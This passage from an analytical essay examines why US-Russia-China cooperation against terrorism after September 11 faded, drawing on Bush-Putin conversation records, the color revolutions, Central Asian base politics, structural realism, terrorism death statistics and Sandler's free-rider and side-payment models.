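Putin then raised the arms treaty that he and Bush had signed in May 2002. The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, was due to vote on it that Friday. Putin said he might delay the vote if the war began first, "so that there is no scandal". He assured Bush that the treaty would pass, and the Duma approved it in May 2003. Putin was protecting an agreement with Washington from the anger that an American war would cause in Moscow, which he would have had little reason to do if he already considered the partnership a fraud.

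The United States also had complaints. On March 24, during the war, Bush called Putin about reports that a Russian company was helping Iraqi forces jam satellite navigation. American officials also worried about night-vision goggles and anti-tank missiles, according to USINFO's *Bush Phones Putin on Russian Hardware Sales to Iraq* (2003).

China also opposed the invasion and wanted the inspections to continue, but it let France, Russia and Germany lead the opposition. Putin told Bush on March 18 that he had just spoken to China's new president, Hu Jintao, who mentioned that one of his best people had died while working on the inspections. China had no comparable bargain with Washington to complain about, because it had given less help and kept their disagreement over Iraq quiet.

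Russian writers disagree about when the break came. Suslov thinks it came over Iraq, when Russia "went from partner to problem" in American eyes. He says Moscow had taken the end of the ABM Treaty calmly. Lukyanov thinks the two sides' different expectations were already obvious in late 2001. The transcripts fit Suslov's account better, because Putin's language about Iraq was much stronger than anything he had said about missile defense or NATO, though he was still inviting Bush to St. Petersburg in March 2003.

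### Munich and missile defense in Europe

Putin made his case in public in Munich in February 2007. He again condemned the invasion of Iraq and the use of force outside international law, complaints Bush had heard before. He now attacked NATO's enlargement as well, and dropped the courtesies of 2002. Lukyanov calls the speech Russia's "public farewell to the illusions of 2001".

By then a new quarrel had begun over Washington's plan to put ten interceptor missiles in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to defend against missiles from Iran. Coleman (2007) reported for the news agency AFP that Putin spelled out his objections on March 28 in a call the White House had initiated. After Bush and Putin met in Germany in June, Bush told reporters that Putin did not consider the system "an act that a friend would do" (the American Presidency Project's *Remarks Following Discussions With President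 Vladimir V. Putin of Russia* (2007)).

Putin also made counteroffers. In July, at the Bush family's house in Maine, he proposed that the United States build a new radar in southern Russia as part of a joint system. Bush called this "very sincere" and "innovative" but said Poland and the Czech Republic had to be "an integral part" of the system, according to The Washington Times (2007). In private that year, Bush was more apologetic. He told Putin, "I must confess I didn't realize the harshness of your reaction to the system," and added, "That's my fault," according to a transcript quoted by the National Security Archive.

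Bush had the better argument on the numbers. Ten interceptors could not stop an attack by Russia, which had many hundreds of long-range missiles, and Putin had said in 2001 that Russia could get past American defenses. But without the ABM Treaty, the United States was free to add more interceptors later. Putin had also told Russians in 2001 that the American withdrawal from the treaty did not threaten them, but at that time the United States had no plan to build anything in Poland.

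### Bucharest and Sochi

NATO's leaders met in Bucharest in April 2008. Bush wanted them to offer Ukraine and Georgia a Membership Action Plan, the program that prepares countries to join. Putin was coming as a guest, and Bush phoned him beforehand to ask him to be "gentlemanly" in his comments, so that Bush could visit him in Sochi afterwards.

France and Germany resisted, and Ukraine and Georgia did not get a NATO Membership Action Plan. But on April 3 the allies declared that both would one day be members, and said they might approve the plan as early as December. They also endorsed the American missile defense sites. Watching America's *We'll Still Meet as Individuals* (2008), a translated press commentary, compares the outcome to a curtsy toward Russia followed by a thumbed nose.

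Putin warned NATO the next day that if Georgia and Ukraine moved toward membership, Russia might recognize the independence of Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Makes Furious but Empty Threats to Georgia and Ukraine* dismissed this as a show of indignation. In August Russia went to war with Georgia and then recognized Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

Bush and Putin last met as presidents in Sochi on April 6. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2008) is based on officials' notes and is not a word-for-word record. In it, Putin says that admitting Ukraine to NATO would create "a field of conflict for you and us, long-term confrontation".

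"Why?" Bush asked.

Putin said that NATO might put bases and new weapons close to Russia. He also said that Ukraine was "an artificial country" created in Soviet times, that 17 million Russians lived there, and that it could split apart. (Ukraine's 2001 census had counted about 8 million ethnic Russians.) He said Russia would rely on Ukrainians who opposed NATO and create problems "all the time". But he also said that if a majority of Ukrainians came to favor membership, "then let them accede". On Georgia, he argued that NATO's protection would encourage its leaders to retake the breakaway regions by force. Bush did not argue, and praised Putin for saying all this directly to NATO, calling it "a good performance".

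Carden quotes the passage on Ukraine at length as proof that enlargement mattered to Putin. It is good evidence of that, but it also supports his opponents' view that Putin never accepted Ukraine as a separate country. Putin called Ukraine artificial in the same answer, and in Slovenia seven years earlier, before any of the supposed breaches, he had complained of its loss. If Ukraine's independence was his main objection, stopping enlargement would have given him only part of what he wanted.

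Bush and Putin sounded more hopeful about missile defense. Putin wanted Russian experts to see what was happening at the Polish and Czech sites "every day and every moment". He said that his generals were proposing new weapons to overwhelm the American shield because these would be cheaper than building their own shield. Bush replied that the system could stop only one or two missiles and that he would have to prove it. At the press conference, Putin said that Russia's attitude to the plans had not changed but that "certain progress is obvious", according to the White House transcript (2008). Their joint declaration recorded both Russia's objection and its appreciation of the American offers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putin sees dispute, Bush a 'breakthrough'*.

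Bin Laden came up once in this conversation, when Putin raised his worry about missile launches from submarines, apparently because the Pentagon wanted to put non-nuclear warheads on some of these missiles to hit terrorists quickly. Putin accepted that there might be no other way to destroy bin Laden in the mountains of Tora Bora. But Russian commanders would have only minutes to work out whether such a missile was carrying a nuclear warhead toward Moscow. Bush agreed that this could lead to a mistake.

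### Was there a bargain?

Nixey gives the bluntest reply to the Russian account. Nobody wrote a bargain down. In his view, Putin wanted the United States to keep out of the former Soviet republics in return, but he never said so, and Washington realized it "only much later". He adds that Russia had little to offer, and that Washington could not have stayed out without betraying those countries. Under the Paris Charter of 1990, which Moscow had also signed, states have the right to choose their own alliances.

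This reply is convincing on NATO but goes too far as a general claim. When Putin announced his help in September 2001, he did hint that he expected something in return, by saying that deeper cooperation would depend on the state of relations. Nixey also concedes that Washington gave too little attention to what Russia was offering because it still thought of Russia as weak.

The clearest example in the transcripts of Washington failing to reciprocate concerns trade. The Jackson-Vanik amendment, a 1974 American law, tied normal trade relations to free emigration from communist countries, and it still applied to Russia. In Slovenia, Putin had complained that China already had permanent normal terms and asked, "Are they more democratic than we are?" *A guy I'd like to be in the same trench with* (Hyra, 2026) recounts that in Shanghai in October 2001, Bush promised to act on the amendment. On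 November 8 he said that he was making "great progress" in Congress. The following April, Putin settled a dispute over imports of American chicken at Bush's urging and said he hoped this would help to end the amendment. Congress did not lift it for Russia until 2012, eleven years after Bush's promise.

Washington did give Russia several other things. American criticism of the war in Chechnya became much quieter, though it never stopped. In June 2001 Bush had told Putin that the use of massive force there was "a terrible thing". In November 2002 he told Russian television that Chechnya was Russia's domestic problem, while still calling for a peaceful solution, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin Changes Tone on NATO Expansion*. Lukyanov thinks Washington gave nothing in return for Russia's concessions, but he writes that the loss of Western sympathy for the separatists probably helped Russia win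 the war. Victory mattered a great deal to Putin, who had built his early popularity on the war.

Bush also supported Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. This is less convincing as a reward for help against terrorism, because Putin had already thanked him for it in Slovenia, three months before the attacks. Russia did not join until 2012.

The arms treaty of May 2002 is a better example. It committed both countries to cut their deployed long-range nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012, roughly a third of what they then had. Neither side had to destroy the warheads it took out of service, but the treaty gave Putin a formal agreement between equals five months after Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Putin's care over the Duma's vote in 2003 suggests that he valued the agreement.

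In Slovenia, Putin had named bin Laden, said that the war in Afghanistan "rocks our boat", and complained that President Bill Clinton never gave him a straight answer on what to do about the Taliban. By December 2001 the United States had driven the Taliban from power, at its own expense and without Russian troops. To Washington, Putin seemed to have gained a lot in exchange for his help.

### How both sides could think they overpaid

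The two governments agreed on most of the facts but came to opposite conclusions about who owed whom. This was possible because a government knows what it has given up but has to guess how much of the other side's help it would have received without those concessions.

Suppose two governments do each other a favor, and each favor takes 10 units of effort and is worth 10 to the recipient. If each government believes the other would have done 80 percent of its favor anyway, for its own reasons, each will count 10 given and 2 received. Both will feel cheated, though the exchange was even. Downs and colleagues also discount what a state would have done anyway when they measure the depth of cooperation, but here each government discounts only the other's contribution.

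Putin overruled his generals to accept American bases in Central Asia, which he considered a historic concession. Washington could argue that the Uzbeks would have agreed anyway and that Russia wanted the Taliban gone. When the United States removed the Taliban, Moscow could argue that the Americans were avenging September 11 and would have invaded whatever Russia did. Both arguments had merit, so neither side felt much gratitude. Bush also gave up criticism over Chechnya that he thought was right, but Putin thought it had always been unjust and that he owed nothing for its end.

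Putin's restraint made the problem worse. He presented the end of the ABM Treaty as harmless and took note of NATO enlargement, so Washington assumed that neither would do much harm to relations. When he later called them betrayals, Americans who heard him thought he was rewriting history. He may have hidden his resentment from the start, or he may have come to resent these decisions only as more of them followed. The transcripts fit either explanation, and in both cases Bush had little warning in 2002 that Putin would hold them against the United States.

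Putin may also have been mild because Russia was weak. Suslov blames American policy for most of the damage, but he attributes Russia's tougher line in the later 2000s primarily to a shift in the global balance of power. As Russia grew richer, it could press claims it had kept quiet about before. But between Putin's mild words in 2002 and his Munich speech, protesters also brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, and he suspected that Washington was behind the protests.

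## The view that fear of regime change ended the cooperation

Between November 2003 and March 2005, protests against rigged elections brought down the governments of Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan in what became known as the color revolutions. All three governments had helped the United States since September 11. Georgia's Eduard Shevardnadze had let American soldiers train his army, Ukraine's Leonid Kuchma had sent troops to Iraq, and Kyrgyzstan's Askar Akayev had given the Americans an air base outside his capital. Other rulers in the region could see that helping Washington against terrorists would not keep protesters from overthrowing them.

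Scholars of authoritarian rule often argue that such rulers judge a foreign power mainly by how it affects their hold on office. On this view, the Kremlin and, in its own way, Beijing came to consider American support for democracy a greater danger than terrorism. The best-known version of the argument is *What Putin Fears Most* (2022), by Person and McFaul, the latter a US ambassador to Moscow under President Obama. They argue that Putin's hostility rose and fell with democratic breakthroughs near Russia, and that he used NATO as a justification afterwards. Weiss's *How Putin Came to Fear ‘Color Revolutions’* (2022) similarly describes Putin as seeing street protest as a major threat to his regime's survival and his own.

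### From an air base to a revolution

The feared sequence starts with a military base. A base brings American money, diplomats and attention, and the host government usually has to make promises about human rights, as Uzbekistan did in a partnership declaration of March 2002. American aid then reaches journalists, election monitors and student groups outside the government. They can do little until the ruler rigs an election. Then the monitors can publish their own count, and the students know how to organize mass protests.

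A ruler facing a revolution has to rely on his police. *The Orange Color of the Bourgeoisie* (2005), an article in a Russian foreign policy journal, compares the events in Georgia and Ukraine to Eastern Europe in the late 1980s, when even the leaders' most loyal associates chose not to defend them, and warns that the same could happen across the former Soviet Union. Activists in the next country can also copy what worked. The Atlantic Council's *How Putin's fear of democracy convinced him to invade Ukraine* describes each revolution as a potential model for neighbors with the same corruption.

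The first step in this sequence is the weakest. Georgia and Ukraine had revolutions but no American bases, Uzbekistan had a base but no revolution, and only Kyrgyzstan had both. But a frightened government can act on a theory that is partly wrong, and the later steps were realistic.

### Georgia and Beslan

Shevardnadze resigned on November 23, 2003, three weeks after a rigged parliamentary election. According to Person and McFaul, his resignation sharply raised tensions between Washington and Moscow, and Putin accused the Americans of installing Mikheil Saakashvili as a puppet.

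Thomas Graham, who handled Russia on Bush's National Security Council, told Frontline in a 2017 interview that Georgia was not a turning point. Moscow blamed Shevardnadze, a former Soviet foreign minister, for the breakup of the Soviet Union and had tried several times to get rid of him. Graham's account is more convincing because Putin had complained to Bush about Shevardnadze at length in Shanghai in 2001, and in 2003 the Russian foreign minister flew to Tbilisi and helped negotiate his resignation.

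Graham dates the real break to the autumn of 2004, starting with a terrorist attack. On September 1, militants demanding that Russian troops leave Chechnya seized a school in Beslan, in the North Caucasus. Bush and Putin spoke by telephone that day, according to the George W. Bush Presidential Library. The siege ended two days later in explosions and gunfire. More than 300 people died, many of them children.

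After Beslan, Putin suggested in a televised speech on September 4 that foreign powers were behind the terrorists. He said that Russia had shown weakness, and that the weak get beaten. Some people wanted to tear off a "juicy" piece of the country, he said, and others were helping them because they still saw a nuclear-armed Russia as a threat. He described terrorism as only an instrument for this purpose. He did not name a country, but Graham thinks he could only have meant the United States. The speech counts against the idea that a common enemy brings rivals together, since Beslan should then have brought Bush and Putin closer.

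Graham also thinks Putin's resentment had some basis. Chechen exiles lived openly in the United States, where supporters ran websites and raised money for the rebellion, and American officials said the law prevented them from stopping this activity. Russian officials asked how Americans would feel if al-Qaeda figures were walking around Moscow. The two governments had disagreed since 2001 about whether to treat the Chechens as enemies, but after Beslan Putin made the much more serious accusation that outsiders were using terrorists against Russia.

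On September 13, within two weeks of the terrorist attack, Putin announced that he would appoint regional governors instead of letting voters elect them. He presented the change as a way to strengthen the state against terrorism, but American officials criticized it as a step away from democracy.

Still, Beslan alone did not end the partnership. Around the American election that November, Putin called Bush a "strong and methodical" politician, according to RFE/RL. He said relations had improved considerably in four years and he hoped the two countries would continue to show unity against terrorism.

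### The Orange Revolution

Bush and Putin met in Santiago, Chile, on November 20, 2004, the day before the second round of Ukraine's presidential election. Bush asked about Putin's centralization of power. A senior American official told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that Putin gave "a very long and detailed explanation" that went "deep into Russian history".

That same day, Kuchma's office in Kyiv had a letter in which Bush thanked him for sending troops to Iraq but warned that if the vote was unfair, Washington would "be obliged to review our relations with Ukraine", as well as with individuals who took part in fraud (RFE/RL's *Bush Warns Ukraine To Conduct Fair Election* (2004)).

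Putin had already openly supported Viktor Yanukovych, the prime minister and Kuchma's chosen successor. In *What President Bush Should Say to President Putin in Bratislava*, Wallander (2005) calls this a diplomatic faux pas and says she watched "in amazement" as Putin painted himself into a corner. When officials declared Yanukovych the winner, hundreds of thousands of people took to the streets. The supreme court ordered a new vote, which the opposition leader, Viktor Yushchenko, won on December 26.

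Graham recalls that the White House saw the new vote as a democratic process working itself out. Putin thought this was nonsense and believed the Americans were using democracy as a "smokescreen" for an advance meant to constrain and weaken Russia. Graham admits that he and his colleagues "didn't pay exaggerated attention" to Putin's thinking about the revolutions.

In Moscow, according to openDemocracy, "orange" became a swear word for anyone who seemed anti-Russian or pro-American. In December 2004, the Bulgarian political scientist Ivan Krastev reported that Gleb Pavlovsky, a Kremlin adviser, had proposed a "preventive counter-revolution". Krastev thought that the European Union worried Moscow even more than the United States did. The same month, Shevtsova (2004), in *Ukraine*, predicted that Russia and similar countries would either be pushed toward new transformations or try to "seal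 themselves up". The Kremlin chose the second course. In 2005 it sponsored Nashi, a youth movement that could fill the streets with Kremlin supporters, and in January 2006 Putin signed a law tightening control over private organizations, especially those with foreign money.

The presidents also talked less. The Bush library's list of released records includes 16 telephone calls between them in 2003, eight in 2004 and two in 2005. It lists no conversation between Santiago and their next meeting three months later, a period that covers the whole Ukrainian crisis. The release is incomplete, and the number of calls recovered to nine in 2006, so the drop may partly reflect which records the library has processed. But it fits Graham's date for the break.

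In his inaugural address of January 2005, Bush made "ending tyranny in our world" the ultimate goal of American policy. An authoritarian government could reasonably conclude that this goal applied to it.

Bush and Putin met again on February 24 in Bratislava, Slovakia. RFE/RL reported that senior Russian officials had complained in the days before about American meddling in Georgia and Ukraine. Bush told reporters that democracies have the rule of law, a free press and a viable opposition. Putin replied that Russia had made its "final choice" in favor of democracy, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005), and he compared his appointed governors to the American Electoral College. Two months later, Bush still described the meeting as "a long talk with Vladimir" about democracy (Iran Watch's *Press Conference with President George W. Bush* (2005)).

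Bush and Putin could still agree on other subjects. The United Nations' *Bush, Putin Call for Syrian Withdrawal From Lebanon* records that in Bratislava both wanted Syria to leave Lebanon and Iran to give up any nuclear weapons ambitions.

### Andijan and the American bases

The third revolution took place in Kyrgyzstan, where American troops were stationed. On March 24, 2005, protesters stormed the government headquarters in Bishkek, the capital, and President Akayev fled to Russia. The Americans had been using the Manas air base, a short drive from the city, since 2001.

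Seven weeks later, on the night of May 12, armed men broke into a prison in Andijan, an Uzbek city near the Kyrgyz border, and freed a group of local businessmen on trial for Islamic extremism. Thousands of people gathered in the main square the next day, many to complain about poverty and injustice. Uzbek troops fired on the crowd. The government put the death toll at 187 and blamed terrorists, while witnesses and human rights groups said several hundred people had died, most of them unarmed.

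The United States joined the calls for an independent international investigation, although the Pentagon wanted to keep its base at Karshi-Khanabad, in southern Uzbekistan. Moscow and Beijing accepted the Uzbek government's account, and China publicly supported the crackdown as part of the fight against the "three evils". On May 25 the Uzbek president, Islam Karimov, arrived in Beijing to a gun salute, and he signed an oil deal there. Russia and China were now using the language of counterterrorism to defend Karimov against American criticism.

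The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization met in Astana, Kazakhstan, on July 5, 2005. In their declaration, they said that the active military phase of the campaign in Afghanistan was over and asked the coalition to set a final date for leaving its bases in member states. They did not mention revolutions. Their official reason, that the campaign had largely succeeded, was doubtful, since the Taliban were fighting harder that year than at any time since their fall.

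The declaration also set no date for the Americans to leave. On July 29, Uzbekistan gave them 180 days. The same day, the United Nations flew more than 400 refugees from Andijan out of Kyrgyzstan to Romania. Washington had supported the evacuation, but Karimov wanted the refugees back. He signed an alliance treaty with Putin on November 14, and the last Americans left Karshi-Khanabad a week later.

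Karimov's closure of the American base is the clearest case of fear of regime change ending counterterrorism cooperation. The base was still useful, and Karimov had enemies among the militants in Afghanistan, but he closed it when he decided that the Americans were a bigger risk to him than the militants.

General Richard Myers, the top American military officer, thought that Russia and China were bullying smaller countries. Alexander Cooley, a political scientist whose chapter on the backlash appears in PONARS Eurasia's *After the Color Revolutions*, gives the smaller countries a larger role. In his work on Central Asia, he argues that local rulers played the great powers against one another, taking money and protection from whichever offered better terms. The most valuable offer to Karimov in 2005 was support without questions about Andijan, which Moscow and Beijing could provide without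 sacrificing anything.

Cooley's argument explains Kyrgyzstan even better. Its leaders signed the Astana declaration too, but kept the American base for another nine years. Kurmanbek Bakiyev, who replaced Akayev, raised the annual rent in 2006 from about $2 million to $17.4 million. In February 2009 he announced in Moscow that he would close the base, the same day Russia promised him about $2 billion in loans and aid. That June, after receiving part of the money, he let the Americans stay for $60 million a year and renamed the base a "transit center".

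Protesters overthrew Bakiyev in April 2010, after Russian television had spent weeks accusing his family of corruption. His successors moved closer to Moscow, which agreed in 2012 to write off nearly $500 million of Kyrgyz debt. The Americans left Manas in June 2014, when most of their troops were leaving Afghanistan anyway. Bakiyev had come to power through a color revolution, and his government was willing to host American forces at the right price, so fear of regime change explains little about how long the base in Kyrgyzstan lasted.

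### Did Washington cause the protests?

The American government spent tens of millions of dollars on democracy programs in Ukraine, including grants to groups that monitored the vote. Before the run-off, Bush wrote to Kuchma threatening penalties for fraud. After Yushchenko's victory, Bush received him at the White House and told him, "Freedom is spreading, and I use the Ukraine as an example," in a recording that WFDD rebroadcast. Western commentators were even less careful. Krastev mocked the "democratic triumphalists" who only wanted to know how many weeks the ruler of Belarus would survive and where the next revolution would be.

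Belarus is good evidence that money and training were not enough to bring down a government. A youth movement called Zubr opposed Alexander Lukashenko, but he stayed in power because he had a firm grip on the police and the opposition was weak. Ukrainians had a stolen election to protest, a strong opposition candidate and a government whose own officials were divided. American help probably made the protests better organized and made it harder for Kuchma to use force, but it did not give hundreds of thousands of people their reason to protest.

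*The Orange Revolution as Crossroad* (2009) argues that the West cannot be held responsible for the growth of autocracy in the region. The order of events supports this for Russia, where Putin had been tightening control over the media, parliament and the courts since 2000. But he reacted to the Orange Revolution with measures, such as Nashi and the law on private organizations, aimed at a problem he had taken less seriously before. Western support probably brought these measures on sooner and gave him an easy way to justify them.

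### Fear of protest or loss of influence?

Person and McFaul give two reasons why the Orange Revolution alarmed Putin. The first is that Ukrainians were close enough to Russians in culture and history that Russians might follow their example. The second is that he wanted an exclusive sphere of influence over the former Soviet Union, and Ukraine was leaving it. The second reason is ordinary great-power rivalry, and in 2001, before any of the protests, Putin already wanted Washington to leave the region to Russia.

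A government that fears protest would be alarmed whenever a crowd overthrows a nearby ruler, while one that wants only influence would object only if the new government leaned toward a rival.

Moscow's behavior abroad mostly fits the second pattern. It helped ease Shevardnadze out of office, and it quickly accepted Bakiyev, who did not threaten its interests. In 2010, after Bakiyev had taken Russian money but let the Americans stay, Russia encouraged his opponents, and Putin telephoned the new leader the day after the uprising. Russia would probably not have done this if it had feared popular uprisings above all else.

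Putin also spoke to Bush in terms of influence when they met in Sochi in 2008. He said that the only reason to bring Ukraine into NATO would be "to cement Ukraine's status as in the Western world", and observed that the Orange leaders had fallen out as soon as they took power (Ukrainska Pravda's *US agency declassifies conversation with Bush*). These remarks are weaker evidence of his motives than they appear, because no president would tell a foreign counterpart that he was afraid of his own citizens.

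Putin's behavior at home is harder to explain by the desire for influence abroad alone, since keeping Ukraine out of NATO did not require a youth movement in Moscow. By December 2011, he had good reason to fear mass protests. Person and McFaul add that the protests against that month's fraudulent parliamentary election, the largest in Russia since 1991, helped to end Obama's attempt to repair relations.

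Their claim about timing is weaker. They write that Putin turned more hostile after each democratic breakthrough, beginning with Serbia in 2000, but they also say that he "did not overreact" to Serbia, and he became Bush's partner a year later. His harshest complaints about NATO came in 2007 and 2008, more than two years after the Orange Revolution. On the other hand, they quote him saying in May 2002 that Ukraine's relations with NATO were "a matter for those two partners", and six years later he was warning Bush of long-term confrontation over those relations. Ukraine's government had changed in between, but Russia had also grown richer and had seen American policy in Iraq.

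The revolutions did not end cooperation all at once either. On September 16, 2005, seven weeks after Uzbekistan told the Americans to leave, Bush and Putin met in the Oval Office. In the White House record, they agree about Iran and North Korea and often joke. Bush said that they had agreed to hold a "strategic dialogue" on the former Soviet states "to dispel rumors" and to understand each other's intentions. Putin answered, "Precisely," and asked for better coordination. He also complained that American officials stopped Russian experts partway through visits to nuclear sites, but he wanted the visits to continue with equal access. Both men evidently knew that suspicion over Russia's neighbors was damaging the relationship and thought that they could still contain it.

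China had no sphere of influence in Georgia or Ukraine to lose, so its reaction is better evidence than Russia's of a fear of regime change. In 2005 the Chinese authorities began investigating private organizations that received foreign money. China's opposition to American bases in Central Asia is weaker evidence, because the bases had worried Beijing since 2001 and it would have wanted them gone even without a revolution. Yet China did not cut back its modest cooperation with Washington, and it let the American customs team start work in Shanghai a month after Akayev fled.

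## The view that terrorism was too small a danger

The first three explanations allow for a better outcome, since the governments might have agreed on whom to call terrorists, Washington might have stayed in the ABM Treaty, and Shevardnadze might have held an honest election. The fourth explanation is that cooperation would have stayed shallow anyway, because terrorists are too weak to change how great powers treat one another. Waltz made this argument in *The Continuity of International Politics* (2002), soon after the attacks.

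Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded structural realism, argued that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to watch any state strong enough to destroy or dominate it. Their behavior toward each other therefore depends mostly on how military and economic power is divided among them. The September 11 attacks hardly changed that division. The next day, the United States still had by far the strongest armed forces, Russia still had the only nuclear arsenal of comparable size, and China's economy was still growing quickly.

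In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, published before the attacks, Waltz had conceded that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumes have changed. Some scholars thought al-Qaeda had changed them. The Social Science Research Council's *The Globalization of Informal Violence, Theories of World Politics* makes the opposing case that large-scale violence by non-state actors casts doubt on the old assumption that distance protects a country. That is a fair point about the safety of Americans, whom two oceans had not protected. But Waltz's theory is about dangers that could lead to a country's conquest or end its position as a great power. Al-Qaeda could reach New York, but it could not do either of these things to the United States.

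Ian Bellany, a British specialist in international relations, was puzzled that Washington wanted a coalition at all. Terrorists lacked the strength that had forced the opponents of Napoleonic France and the Soviet Union to combine. In *September 11*, Bellany (2002) doubted that other states could add enough resources to justify sharing American plans with them. He was probably right about resources, but the United States also needed the bases and air routes of Central Asia.

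### How many people terrorists kill

John Mueller, an American political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have spent years comparing terrorism with other hazards. An American's annual chance of being killed by a terrorist in the United States was 1 in 4 million over the 40 years to 2015, which include September 11, according to Mueller and Stewart (2015), in *Immense Fear Over a Limited Threat to Americans*. For the years after 2001 it was 1 in 110 million. People tend to treat a risk as acceptable if it kills fewer than 1 in 1 million a year, or 1 in 2 million in some studies, according to the Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian research group in Washington. By such criteria, Mueller and Stewart (2010), in *Hardly Existential*, judged the risk from terrorism acceptable in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

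Worldwide deaths from terrorism were also low. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, lists deaths from transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country, for every year from 1968. There were 3,572 in 2001 and fewer than 1,000 in every earlier year. The 13 years from 1988 to 2000 together had 3,495, slightly fewer than 2001 alone. By comparison, about 40,000 people a year died on American highways.

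The risk of being killed by terrorism was much higher in 2001 than the average over decades. Nearly 3,000 deaths in a country of about 285 million people is a risk of roughly 1 in 95,000, more than ten times the looser of the two limits. In the autumn of 2001, nobody could know that the following years would be so quiet.

The averages are also a poor guide to the danger in Russia. The Beslan siege alone killed 333 people, about 1 in every 430,000 Russians, and the apartment explosions of 1999 had killed nearly as many. Russia exceeded the limit of 1 in 1 million twice in six years. Its terrorists also came out of a separatist war, which made them part of a threat to the country's territory, the kind of danger structural realists take seriously.

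But Russia shared only part of that danger with anyone else. Moscow itself estimated that most of the rebels in Chechnya were locals. Most terrorism is domestic in this sense. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, count just over three domestic attacks for every transnational one between 1970 and 2000, and more than 12 between 2005 and 2020. A government that faces mainly domestic terrorism has less to gain from what other governments do abroad.

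Death rates are an imperfect measure of what worries a great power, because governments plan for what a rival could do in a war even if they expect no war. In January 2001, Tenet named China alongside terrorism among the top three concerns for American security, although China's armed forces were not killing Americans.

### What Bush told Putin about China

Bush ranked the dangers similarly in private. "China is the biggest long term problem for both of us," he told Putin, according to the National Security Archive. Putin answered, "More for you." Bush replied, "They're not on our border."

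IANS, an Indian news agency, reports that this exchange took place in the Oval Office on September 16, 2005. It also reports that Bush had described China as a possible long-term challenge when the two men first met, in June 2001. If so, his view of China was much the same before the attacks and four years after them, although he had called China an ally against terrorism in between. One would expect this from Waltz's argument.

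The remark is weaker evidence than it looks. Bush said "long term", and a president can consider China the biggest problem over the coming decades while still treating al-Qaeda as the most urgent one. He also had a reason to exaggerate, since he was talking to the leader of a country that might otherwise move closer to Beijing.

He was in effect offering Putin a second common enemy, a great power. Putin did not accept it and, according to IANS, thought Western military power near Russia was the more urgent problem. So even a large enemy may not bring two states together if they disagree about which of them it threatens more.

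### Why states leave the work to others

An attack on a terrorist group's camps makes every country the group targets safer, including those that did nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good and use the term free riders for those who enjoy it without contributing. Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, conclude that governments usually do too little to attack terrorist groups and too much to guard their own territory.

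Sandler's earlier paper has a simple version with two countries. Each attack on the terrorists gives each country a benefit of 4, but the country that carries it out also loses 6. If both attack, each receives 8 and loses 6, for a net gain of 2. If only one attacks, it has a net loss of 2 while the other gains 4. Whatever the other country does, a government is better off by 2 if it does not attack. Both therefore do nothing and gain nothing, though each would have gained 2 if both had attacked.

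Guarding one's own territory has the opposite problem. In Sandler's numbers, extra protection gives a benefit of 6 to the country that adds it but imposes a loss of 4 on each of the two countries, partly because terrorists move on to easier targets. Each country protects itself because its own gain exceeds its own loss, and both end up worse off by 2. Something similar happened after airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. Aircraft hijackings fell sharply, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose over the next three years.

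Arce and Sandler point out one exception, that a government may go on the offensive without help if terrorists aim mostly at its country. The United States was in this position, since 219 of the 348 attacks in Sandler's count for 2001 were against American interests.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler work out how far the other targets can then free ride. Suppose each unit of effort against the terrorists costs two countries the same amount, but one country benefits more from it. That country keeps adding effort until the benefit of another unit only equals its cost. The other country would have stopped sooner, so it already has more protection than it would have paid for and contributes nothing, even though it also benefits.

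A government deciding whether to let the United States use its bases also has to consider that helping may make its own country a target. In April 1986, American planes flew from British bases to bomb Libya, and attacks on both American and British interests rose sharply over the next three months.

The war in Afghanistan looks a lot like this. The United States did most of the fighting, while Russia and China gained from the removal of the Taliban. Even the arming of the Northern Alliance fits, because the United States started paying for the weapons once it was more concerned about the Taliban than Russia was.

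Sandler adds that a government may not want to act against a state that sponsors terrorists if it has lucrative contracts there. He gives no example, but China's arms sales to Iran are a good one.

### Buying help with side payments

A state that wants more help than others will give freely can offer a side payment, which is a concession on one issue in return for help on another. The invented numbers below show how much room three countries have for such a deal when a separate act against terrorists costs 6 for whichever country carries it out.

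| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the act to each country | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Net gain from acting unaided | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Value of a further act, after the value halves | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Net gain from a further act, unaided | −2 | −4 | −5 |

At first Washington acts alone. But suppose Russia can do something useful that Washington cannot, such as sharing maps from an earlier war. Russia would lose 2 by doing it, so it needs a side payment of at least 2. Washington would gain 8, so it will pay up to 8. Any payment between 2 and 8 leaves both better off. China needs at least 4, so Washington and China could agree on a payment between 4 and 8.

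The wide range makes a deal easy to reach, but it also makes it easy for one side to resent how the gains are divided. At a price of 3, Russia gains 1 and Washington gains 5. At a price of 7, Russia gains 5 and Washington gains 1.

If the most useful things have been done and a further act is worth half as much to everyone, Washington will give at most 4 for it. Russia needs 4 in return, so neither it nor Washington would gain from the trade. China needs 5, so trade with both countries stops even though no one has broken a promise.

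A deal among all three countries could still work. The further Russian act is worth 7 to them together and costs 6. The United States could pay nearly 4 and China nearly 1, and Russia would still gain. But China would have to pay Russia for helping the United States, and it would get the same benefit if it paid nothing.

A larger danger makes every act against it more valuable. If the first act were worth three times as much to each country (24, 12 and 6), Russia would act without any payment and China would break even. Waltz's view and the free-rider problem are therefore separate arguments that support each other. States can also free ride on protection against a very large danger, as members of military alliances often do.

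Sandler's models leave out rivalry. A government that sees an American success as partly its own loss will demand more in return for its help, and may refuse anything Washington is willing to offer. Chinese leaders who feared encirclement therefore had reason to be wary of American bases in Central Asia, whatever they thought of al-Qaeda.

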